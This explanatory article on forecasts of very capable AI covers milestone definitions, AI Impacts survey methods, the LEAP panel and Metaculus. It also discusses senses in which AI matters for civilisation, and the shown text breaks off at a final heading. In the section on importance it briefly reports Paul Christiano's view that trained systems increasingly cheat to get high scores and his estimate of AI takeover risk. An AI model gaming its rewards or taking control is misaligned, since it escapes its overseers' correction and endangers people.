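# When very capable AI may arrive, and whether its development matters for civilisation

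## The milestones being forecast and the claims about their importance

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build computer systems for work that people do with their minds, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Two claims about the field's future often appear together in papers, company statements and political debate. The first is that AI able to do most or all human intellectual work may arrive within years or a couple of decades. The second is that the development of such AI matters for the whole human species, not only for the industries that buy it.

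Someone can accept a forecast of when very capable AI will arrive without accepting that it matters for civilisation, and vice versa. The two claims need different evidence. Expert surveys, trends in test scores and measurements inside AI companies provide evidence about the date. The importance of very capable AI depends on what the systems would do, who would control them and whether anyone could undo the results. Both claims are vague until the speaker says which AI they mean and how it would matter.

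### Milestones, from easier to harder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has the most finely graded definitions. Several are thought experiments about staffing.

- An automated coder is AI so good at software that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group worded it this way in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has a numerical version: with no human programmers, and on 5% of the company's computing power, the AI must get as much coding done as today's human staff would without AI.
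- A superhuman AI researcher exists once an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Coding skill is not enough for this. The system also needs "research taste", the group's term for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. As a working test, the system would have the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and would then have to be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States.
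- Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. On the group's yardstick, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are milestones in AI research alone, so a system could reach both and still be of little use in other work, such as arguing a court case. Forecasters watch them because such a system could do the research needed to build its own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each generation sped up the development of the next, progress would accelerate by itself in an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. The order of the milestones is more certain than the time between them. In some of the simulations behind the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the step from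 superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence took months, and in others the explosion stalled until more computing power became available.

Surveys use other milestones. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 AI researchers answered at least one question. Some gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labour, reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both milestones include manual work, which top-expert-dominating AI excludes, and both require machines to be cheaper than people. Neither requires machines to be better by a wide margin, so superintelligence requires more skill, but across a narrower range of work.

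The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably fill every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the way people respond to the wording of the questions. An "experts' date" quoted from this survey is therefore ambiguous unless the question is specified.

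Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because it is defined by its effects, it does not fit into a ranking of milestones by capability. Moderately capable systems might qualify if they were used everywhere, but a superintelligence that was never used outside the laboratory would not.

### Why "AGI by 2030" is not yet a forecast

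Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters differ on exactly what qualifies. The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term in favour of its own milestones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long used the phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its rival Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", and in March 2025 told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that Anthropic meant AI with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

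Two people who both forecast "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different things. One may mean AGI in OpenAI's sense. That forecast may already have come true, since OpenAI said when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that the model likely marked the onset of AGI in that sense, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The other may mean HLMI, which covers every task, including surgery and fitting a boiler. If a system in 2030 does most office work well but cannot hold a spanner, only the first person will say that AGI has arrived, even though both agree on every fact about the system.

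Even her definition leaves unclear whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether the system must actually be doing the work or only be able to. The two may also differ in confidence, since "by 2030" could mean near certainty to one of them and an even chance to the other.

### Reading a distribution, a median and a condition

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years rather than naming one, and report points on the resulting curve. At the end of December 2025, in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance by mid-2032 (the median) and a 90% chance by 2085 (the 90th percentile).

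The curve is lopsided, with the early point five years before the median and the late point more than fifty years after it. Many things could delay a technology by decades, but it cannot arrive before today. Someone whose median is 2032 is therefore not predicting that the event will happen that year, and should not be surprised if it happens in 2028 or 2050. On a curve of this shape, the most likely single year comes before the median. *AI 2027* took its name from a most likely year. By the time it was published, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

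A group's forecast date also depends on how the individual answers were combined. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each participant's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. The 2047 figure is therefore not the median of the participants' individual 50% dates, and it does not show how widely they disagreed.

Many forecasts also hold only under a condition. The HLMI question told participants to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", which sets aside a large war or a collapse of research funding. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn such a statement into a plain forecast, the reader has to add a view on the condition:

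P(2027) = P(2027 | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(2027 | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

To use invented numbers, if the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown were 30%, the overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45. An event that is likely without a slowdown would then be slightly less likely than not overall. The condition matters a lot because Lifland and colleagues call for the industry to pause in the same post. If the industry does pause and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, their forecast will not have been wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

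Forecasts also go out of date quickly, so a predicted date means little unless the reader knows when the forecaster gave it. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues thought 2027 likely, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

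### AI systems in December 2026

OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November 2026. OpenAI puts it 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional assignments, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. It is also the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test. Some of the strongest systems are not on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks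 examining Anthropic's internal research and concluded that progress there is about twice as fast as a year earlier, with people still in control of the process. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises one of the assessment's conclusions, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, the superhuman AI researcher has not arrived. AI may also perform less well on real work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI there handles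 much shorter tasks than projections from benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

### Three senses of importance

"Important for civilisation" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The claim that AI matters for civilisation can mean that it will bring economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is what makes AI "transformative". The change need not be disastrous or permanent. Machines would have to do a large share of the economy's work, cheaply enough for employers to want them, and firms and governments would have to put them to use. AI Impacts told its survey participants to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) don't give a date for economic upheaval. Slow adoption, a shortage of power stations or work that customers want a human to do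 could delay the upheaval for years after the technology existed.

The phrase can also refer to a risk of existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a permanent loss of control to AI systems. More has to go wrong for this: some AI systems, or people using them, would need the means to overpower everyone else and would have to act against what most people want, safeguards would have to fail, and recovery would have to be impossible. Broad economic change isn't required, since a system might be dangerous through its skill at hacking or persuasion long before it could run a farm. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that the requirements could be met soon, because he thinks today's training methods produce systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Christiano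 (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the world will do better, but expects the risk to stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

In the remaining sense, AI is important because its development could settle, for a very long time, who or what shapes the future, even if humanity survives and becomes rich. This would involve lock-in, in which a state of the world, such as a set of rulers or values, becomes fixed. Lock-in requires a period in which the outcome is still open, and then something that protects the outcome from revolt, decay and changes of mind. If later generations could reverse the result, AI would have been one more large event in history. In the version of *AI 2027* where developers succeed in making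 AI do what they intend, power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it. *AI 2027* thus illustrates how most people could lose their say without humans losing control to a machine, but as fiction it is not evidence that either will happen. How much weight a very long future deserves is a separate ethical question, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly or most, is one answer to it.

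The effects of AI could be important in any of these senses without being bad. A lasting settlement could be just, and an economy several times larger could end most poverty.

### How dates and stakes combine

AI Impacts asked about timing and stakes separately in its questionnaire. On stakes, it told participants to assume that HLMI will exist "at some point" and asked how good or bad the result would be for humanity in the long run. Researchers who expect HLMI in 2030 can therefore give the same answer as those who expect it in 2100.

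The chance that a given milestone leads to an AI catastrophe by 2040 is roughly the chance that the milestone comes early enough, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose one person puts the chance of arrival at 80% and the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 5%, while another puts them at 10% and 40%. Both get 4%, despite disagreeing about the timing and the danger. New test scores might change the second person's mind considerably, while the first would learn more from evidence about whether developers can control their systems.

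A near date makes preparation more urgent. If a safeguard takes ten years to build and the milestone is three years away, someone has to start now or find a quicker safeguard. But a near date does not show that the milestone is dangerous. Someone may expect the automated coder next year and regard it as a very good programming tool. It is equally common to make the reverse mistake and treat a frightening account of what superintelligence could do as evidence of when it will be built. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2080s can still think it the most consequential invention in history, and may reasonably favour slow work such as basic research over emergency laws.

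When very capable AI arrives and how much it matters are logically independent questions, but they are connected in practice. Lifland and colleagues hold that AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to give it the goals its developers intend. If they are right, an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one, so evidence for a near date is also indirect evidence for high stakes. That inference depends on their claim about readiness, which needs its own support. Concern about the stakes can also affect the date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and if enough governments and companies came to share his worry, the milestones would arrive later.

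## Surveys of AI researchers

Since at least 2009, survey teams have asked AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the best-known early surveys in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run four surveys with nearly the same questions, all led by Katja Grace (2025). In an interview with TIME (2024), she argued that people who listen only to the five loudest researchers on Twitter get quite a different picture of what AI researchers think.

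*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the December 2024 round, and a Hungarian press article in Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives that round's main figures.

| Survey | Who received it | Answers (response rate) | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
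|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference audiences, a Greek AI association, the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040, on an easier definition | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
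| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at the same six | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

The top row is not directly comparable with the rest. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much easier target than the AI Impacts milestone. About two-thirds of their answers came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, and only 29 came from the most-cited authors. Their 2040 is also a median answer, while AI Impacts takes its dates from an averaged curve. The difference between 2040 and 2061 therefore does not show that researchers lost confidence between 2013 and 2016.

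The AI Impacts rows are easier to compare. The HLMI date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022. (*2022 ai expert survey results*, the first report on the 2022 round, gave the date as 2059, and some press accounts still do.) The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the 2024 round. The early end of the forecast moved by only two years in the 2023 round, when the combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, against 2029 in the previous round. TIME incorrectly reported this shift as a decade.

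Forecasts for concrete tasks also moved less. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Of the 32 tasks included in both 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Some difference is natural, because forecasts for tasks already expected within a decade had less room to move than one for a milestone in 2060. Compared with 2016, though, forecasts had moved later for 15 of 18 tasks but earlier for HLMI, so researchers did not change their minds about HLMI simply because the individual steps had all arrived ahead of schedule.

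### From three answers to one date

The curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's answers starts from three pairs of a probability and a date.

Take an invented respondent in October 2023. The questionnaire asks in how many years HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and she writes 5, 17 and 40. Those are three points on a curve showing her probability that HLMI will have arrived by each future year. To fill in the rest, the analysts use a gamma distribution, a standard family of lopsided curves that start at zero today and climb towards certainty. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, pick out one curve from the family, and a computer looks for the pair that brings the curve closest to the three points. For her, a shape of 2 and a scale of 10 years work well:

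F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/10) × e^(−t/10)

Here t is the number of years after the survey. The formula gives 9% at 5 years, 51% at 17 and 91% at 40, each about one percentage point from her answer. It also gives figures she did not, such as a 26% chance within ten years.

The last step is to average the curves for each year. Suppose a more sceptical colleague answered 15, 100 and 350 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 150 years fits his answers, and it reaches 50% after 104 years, in 2127. Her curve reaches 50% in 2040. At 31 years, her curve is at 82% and his is at 19%, so the average is 50% and the group's date is 2054. That is much earlier than the midpoint between their individual 50% dates, which falls in the 2080s, because her curve has completed most of its rise by 2054 while his has barely started.

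The 2023 date for HLMI comes from 1,714 such curves and required several judgement calls. Some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. In 2022 they had entered the largest number that any other respondent gave. They also dropped the answers of 206 people whose probabilities fell as time passed, which is logically impossible. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines how far such choices affect the results. It recommends showing the spread of opinion by shading the middle half of the individual curves. The published chart has a narrow band around the 2023 average because the sample was large enough to measure that average well. Readers often mistake the narrow band for agreement among researchers, which the recommended shading would prevent.

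### Asking for years or for probabilities

Only half the respondents answered the question in the same form as the invented researcher. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions collect the same information, and AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the two groups should not differ in what they believe.

In 2023, respondents asked to supply years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) even odds of arriving by 2040, while those asked to supply probabilities gave it even odds by 2057. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. A plausible reason is that people hesitate to assign a high probability to a date that sounds close, whereas someone asked when HLMI will be 90% likely must name a year. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups' answers. AI Impacts split respondents evenly because that makes for a good experiment,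 and nobody has shown that the truth lies between the two answers.

The change of wording thus moved the date by more than the well-known shift between 2022 and 2023 did. That shift is still real, because each round used both versions of the question, so a constant bias largely cancels out when the rounds are compared. Even the 2023 respondents given the version that produces later dates expected a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for all 2022 respondents combined. Among respondents asked for years, a difference as large as the one between the two rounds would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). The surveys are better evidence that researchers now expect a shorter wait than they are for any particular date. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the version that produces earlier dates, which is another reason not to compare their 2040 date directly with the later results.

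### Why occupations come decades after tasks

Wording affects forecasts far more when the question changes from tasks to occupations. Respondents predicted that full automation of labour (all occupations) would come later than HLMI (all tasks), by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The gap should be close to zero, since occupations consist of tasks.

AI Impacts asks the two questions of different, randomly chosen people, so no respondent has to notice the conflict between the answers. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the gap arose because one group had more optimists. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 results also left it unexplained. There are several possible explanations, each with different implications for how far to trust the answers.

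- The questions may describe the same event, with the word "occupation" merely bringing slower change to mind than the word "task". In that case most respondents have no settled view of the date, and both published figures are largely products of the questionnaire.
- Respondents may be reacting to what came before. Those who forecast full automation first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. If dwelling on hard cases made them more careful, the later date deserves more weight and the HLMI date is too early. If it only fixed a distant year in their minds, the HLMI date is the better one.
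- Only the HLMI question asked people to assume undisrupted science. The full-automation date may therefore include the chance of a disaster, and then the two answers could both be sincere. But to move even odds from 2047 to 2116, respondents would have to think such a disaster likely and expect it to cost generations.
- People may picture jobs actually disappearing, with all the delays that laws, customers and employers would cause. The instruction to leave adoption aside is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, which is exactly what the instruction rules out. If respondents read it the same way, the HLMI date can stand as a forecast of capability and the later date is about something else.
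- "Every task" may suggest the short, well-defined problems on which researchers test their systems, while "every occupation" suggests responsibility, coordination and dealing with the unexpected. The HLMI date would then refer to an easier milestone than the definition describes.

Given the known wording effects, the first of these is probably at work, but no published research has yet separated it from the others. AI Impacts could easily answer part of the question by asking half of the HLMI group about surgeons and truck drivers first, or by giving both groups the same assumption about disruption.

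Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in another way. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and far from the 93-year wait for full automation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because HLMI requires machines to beat people at everything and so depends on the slowest area, not the typical one. On the other hand, the calculation ignores any acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

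The reanalysis recommends combining the task and occupation answers for anyone who needs a single number. *2022 ai expert survey results* had already acknowledged that its headline date was biased because it left out the occupation answers. Combining them keeps the more quotable task answers from representing all the data, though it doesn't show what researchers would say if they saw the conflict between their answers and had to resolve it.

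### Who answered and who did not

A response rate of 10 or 15% is ordinary for a large survey of specialists. It distorts the result only if the people who reply hold different views from the people who don't. For example, researchers who worry about superintelligence might be keener to answer a survey about it.

In 2023, AI Impacts took two precautions that help bring in people with no particular interest in the topic. Its invitations described the subject only vaguely, and it offered everyone $50. It had first tested the payment by offering it to about a thousand people and not to another thousand, and response was substantially higher in the group offered money.

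Grace and colleagues then looked for signs of bias. Most groups whose response rates they could compare replied at similar rates, but senior authors, those with more than 1,000 citations, were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, according to AI Impacts. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the sample. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, compared with 73% in 2022, so few people dropped out after seeing the questions. The 2023 respondents from the two conferences surveyed in 2022 held much the same opinions as the full sample, so adding four venues does not explain the earlier date.

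These checks are reassuring about visible traits such as citations and publication venue, but they cannot show what the 85% who did not reply believe about HLMI. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Both groups had access to the same published research, so something other than the technical evidence must account for part of the difference. Because the groups differ, the overall date depends partly on how many people from each reply.

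According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These researchers work with the strongest unreleased systems. If they share their employers' expectations, a survey that represented them properly would give a date earlier than 2042.

The answers were also old when they were published. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for recent surveys in July 2025, Grace replied that the results "should be out soon". They appeared more than a year later, in September 2026, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Respondents answered in December 2024, so they could not have taken GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries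 into account.

### Doubts about scaling current methods

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce it. Scaling means training the same kinds of system with more computing power and data.

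The AAAI question contained no date, so this figure is not a forecast that AGI is far away, though people often quote it as one. A researcher can believe that a new idea is necessary and also expect somebody to have it soon. There is some evidence that this combination is common. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. In the poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must hold both views. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI, matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, is less demanding than HLMI.

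The meaning of "current approaches" also changes as developers alter how they train models and what tools they give them. Two researchers who agree about every such change may still disagree about whether the result counts as the current approach. The AAAI result is best read as a warning against simply extending today's trends, since in early 2025 most of the academics in the sample did not expect extending current approaches to be enough. It is weak evidence about the probability of HLMI by 2042, and the systems released since then may have changed some researchers' minds.

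### What knowing the field qualifies researchers to predict

People who build AI systems know which problems have resisted years of effort and which have merely been unfashionable, and they can tell a real advance from a good demonstration. This gives them an advantage on questions close to their work, such as whether a well-funded laboratory could automate a given task within a few years. But they make mistakes even on these questions. They predicted that AI would produce publishable mathematics about twenty years after writing a bestselling novel, and it has produced such mathematics much sooner than they expected.

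HLMI is further from anyone's daily work, and a specialist in image recognition may know little about robot hands. When HLMI arrives also depends on investment, chip supply, electricity and politics, which computer scientists are not trained in. Researchers get quick feedback on their experiments but almost none on thirty-year predictions, so they have had little chance to learn from their errors. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly.

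The answers about what follows HLMI suggest that many respondents had not thought the scenario through. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what these researchers expect the following year to look like once a machine can do every human task better and more cheaply, and suspects that they assume life will continue at its normal pace. The challenge is fair, but respondents could coherently expect slow progress after HLMI, since the need for factories, experiments or computing power might cause delays even when machines do all the thinking.

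Averaging many opinions helps with some of these weaknesses. If one researcher guesses too early and another too late for unrelated reasons, their errors tend to cancel, so a large group's average can be more accurate than most of its members. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares. If a questionnaire makes every respondent's answer ten years too late, the average will also be ten years too late, however many people are surveyed. The gaps between answers given as years and as probabilities, and between answers about tasks and about occupations, show that shared errors in these surveys can reach decades.

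By December 2024, a broad group of published researchers, few of whom had specially studied the subject, gave even odds of HLMI within 18 years when asked about tasks. The surveys therefore still show that company executives and a few enthusiasts are not the only people who take such dates seriously. They do not establish whether the dates are right, and for that it helps to ask people whose forecasting skill has been measured.

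## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round of its survey, so a change in the result can come from new respondents as well as from changed minds. Forecasting panel organisers instead recruit members who agree to answer repeatedly. They write down in advance what will settle each question and put the same questions to comparison groups, such as the general public or superforecasters (people whose measured record on short-term questions is unusually accurate). When a question resolves, everyone can see which group forecast more accurately.

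Nobody can check a forecast without a rule for judging whether it came true. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this complaint about "AGI 2027", a prediction that the investor Nathan Benaich published without a definition in his *State of AI Report* in October 2026.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, began polling its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in mid-2025. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of experts at 339. They are a more varied group than the people AI Impacts surveyed, who had all published technical papers. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts who answered that round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research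 staff at policy think tanks. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

Because the membership is stable, FRI can track how individual members' answers change. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Members answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. With two separate samples, shifts this small could easily have come from differences in who replied.

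The same wave included a question about AGI, with an unusually demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They then said when they would expect this, assuming it happens.

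The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

### How the condition and the definition shape the date

The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, so it does not mean that the experts give even odds of AGI by 2050. Multiplying by the chance that the condition holds gives a rough overall figure:

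P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, which implies a 50% chance by around 2057. These figures are approximate because the member who gave the middle answer to one question may not have given the middle answer to the other.

The definition also makes the date later in several ways. AI must outperform professionals in every occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it does so. If AI overtook the best programmers, accountants and lawyers in 2030 but could not match good hospital managers until 2048, AGI would arrive in 2048. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count, however capable. Half the panel would also have to notice and agree, which could take time. A footnote to FRI's announcement gives a higher standard, "top human performance", so the published account of the milestone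 is not quite consistent.

In other respects LEAP's AGI is easier than the surveys' high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It needs no physical skill and can cost more than a human worker. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI, which looks like a lesser achievement. The two groups contain different people, and LEAP's wording may explain some of the gap. LEAP defines AGI by occupations, and questions about occupations also produced later dates in AI Impacts' surveys.

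The LEAP experts think AI could transform society before it reaches this level. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as great as agriculture's, while their other answers imply a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The 2050 date alone is therefore not enough to judge when upheaval might begin.

FRI's tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, did not update the AGI date. Members forecast what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, so their answers do not depend on their views about timing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. In mid-November, Lee still cited the eighth wave for LEAP's AGI date, which predates both GPT-6 Astra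 and the November update by Lifland and colleagues.

### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time. On questions about dates, each user supplies a probability curve, and the site averages the curves and takes the community median from the result, as AI Impacts does. But Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. Under its published formula, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and weights forecast number *n* in proportion to e^√n.

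When a Metaculus question has 1,800 forecasters, the newest 60 or so carry about half the total weight in the median. This keeps the median current when early users lose interest. But the count of 1,800 overstates how many people determine the current figure, and a few dozen active users can move it considerably. Users also choose which questions to answer, so those who return to an AGI question are probably unusually interested in AI.

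The site has two well-known questions on the subject. The one on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), a test of common-sense language understanding and a school mathematics exam. The system must also learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on the "first general AI system" sets harder tests. It requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, as does Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market. The system must also answer expert-level questions, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car when fitted with suitable robotic hardware. A public demonstration can settle either question, as can a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria.

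The Metaculus community's median forecast for the first general AI system has moved later since early 2025. A snapshot of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), taken no later than February 2025, has a median of April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By late October 2025, a related Metaculus page created by Anthony (2020) showed a median of June 2033, with the middle half between October 2028 and June 2045. A page archived by Longterm Wiki gives a median of September 2032 for mid-March 2026, and Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gave October 2032 in late July.

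Part of the shift during 2025 came from the passage of time. The early 2025 curve gave a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026, and as each month passed without such a system, forecasters had to move that month's probability to later dates. New users can also change the result without anyone changing their mind. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to about 1,800 over the period, and the weighting formula counts new forecasters heavily. The later date is therefore poor evidence that Metaculus users saw AI progress slow down. None of these readings is recent enough to show how the community responded to the forecasts for 2027 that Lifland and colleagues published in November.

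In a snapshot from no later than December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. By late July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, so the milestone was still forecast to be about two years away, even though AI had advanced from school mathematics to research problems in the meantime.

The most likely explanation is that the criteria require tests developers have little reason to run on a flagship model, such as an old-fashioned Turing test or a measure of how many hours it needs to learn an Atari game. The median may therefore partly reflect when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests.

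### Criteria that drift from what people care about

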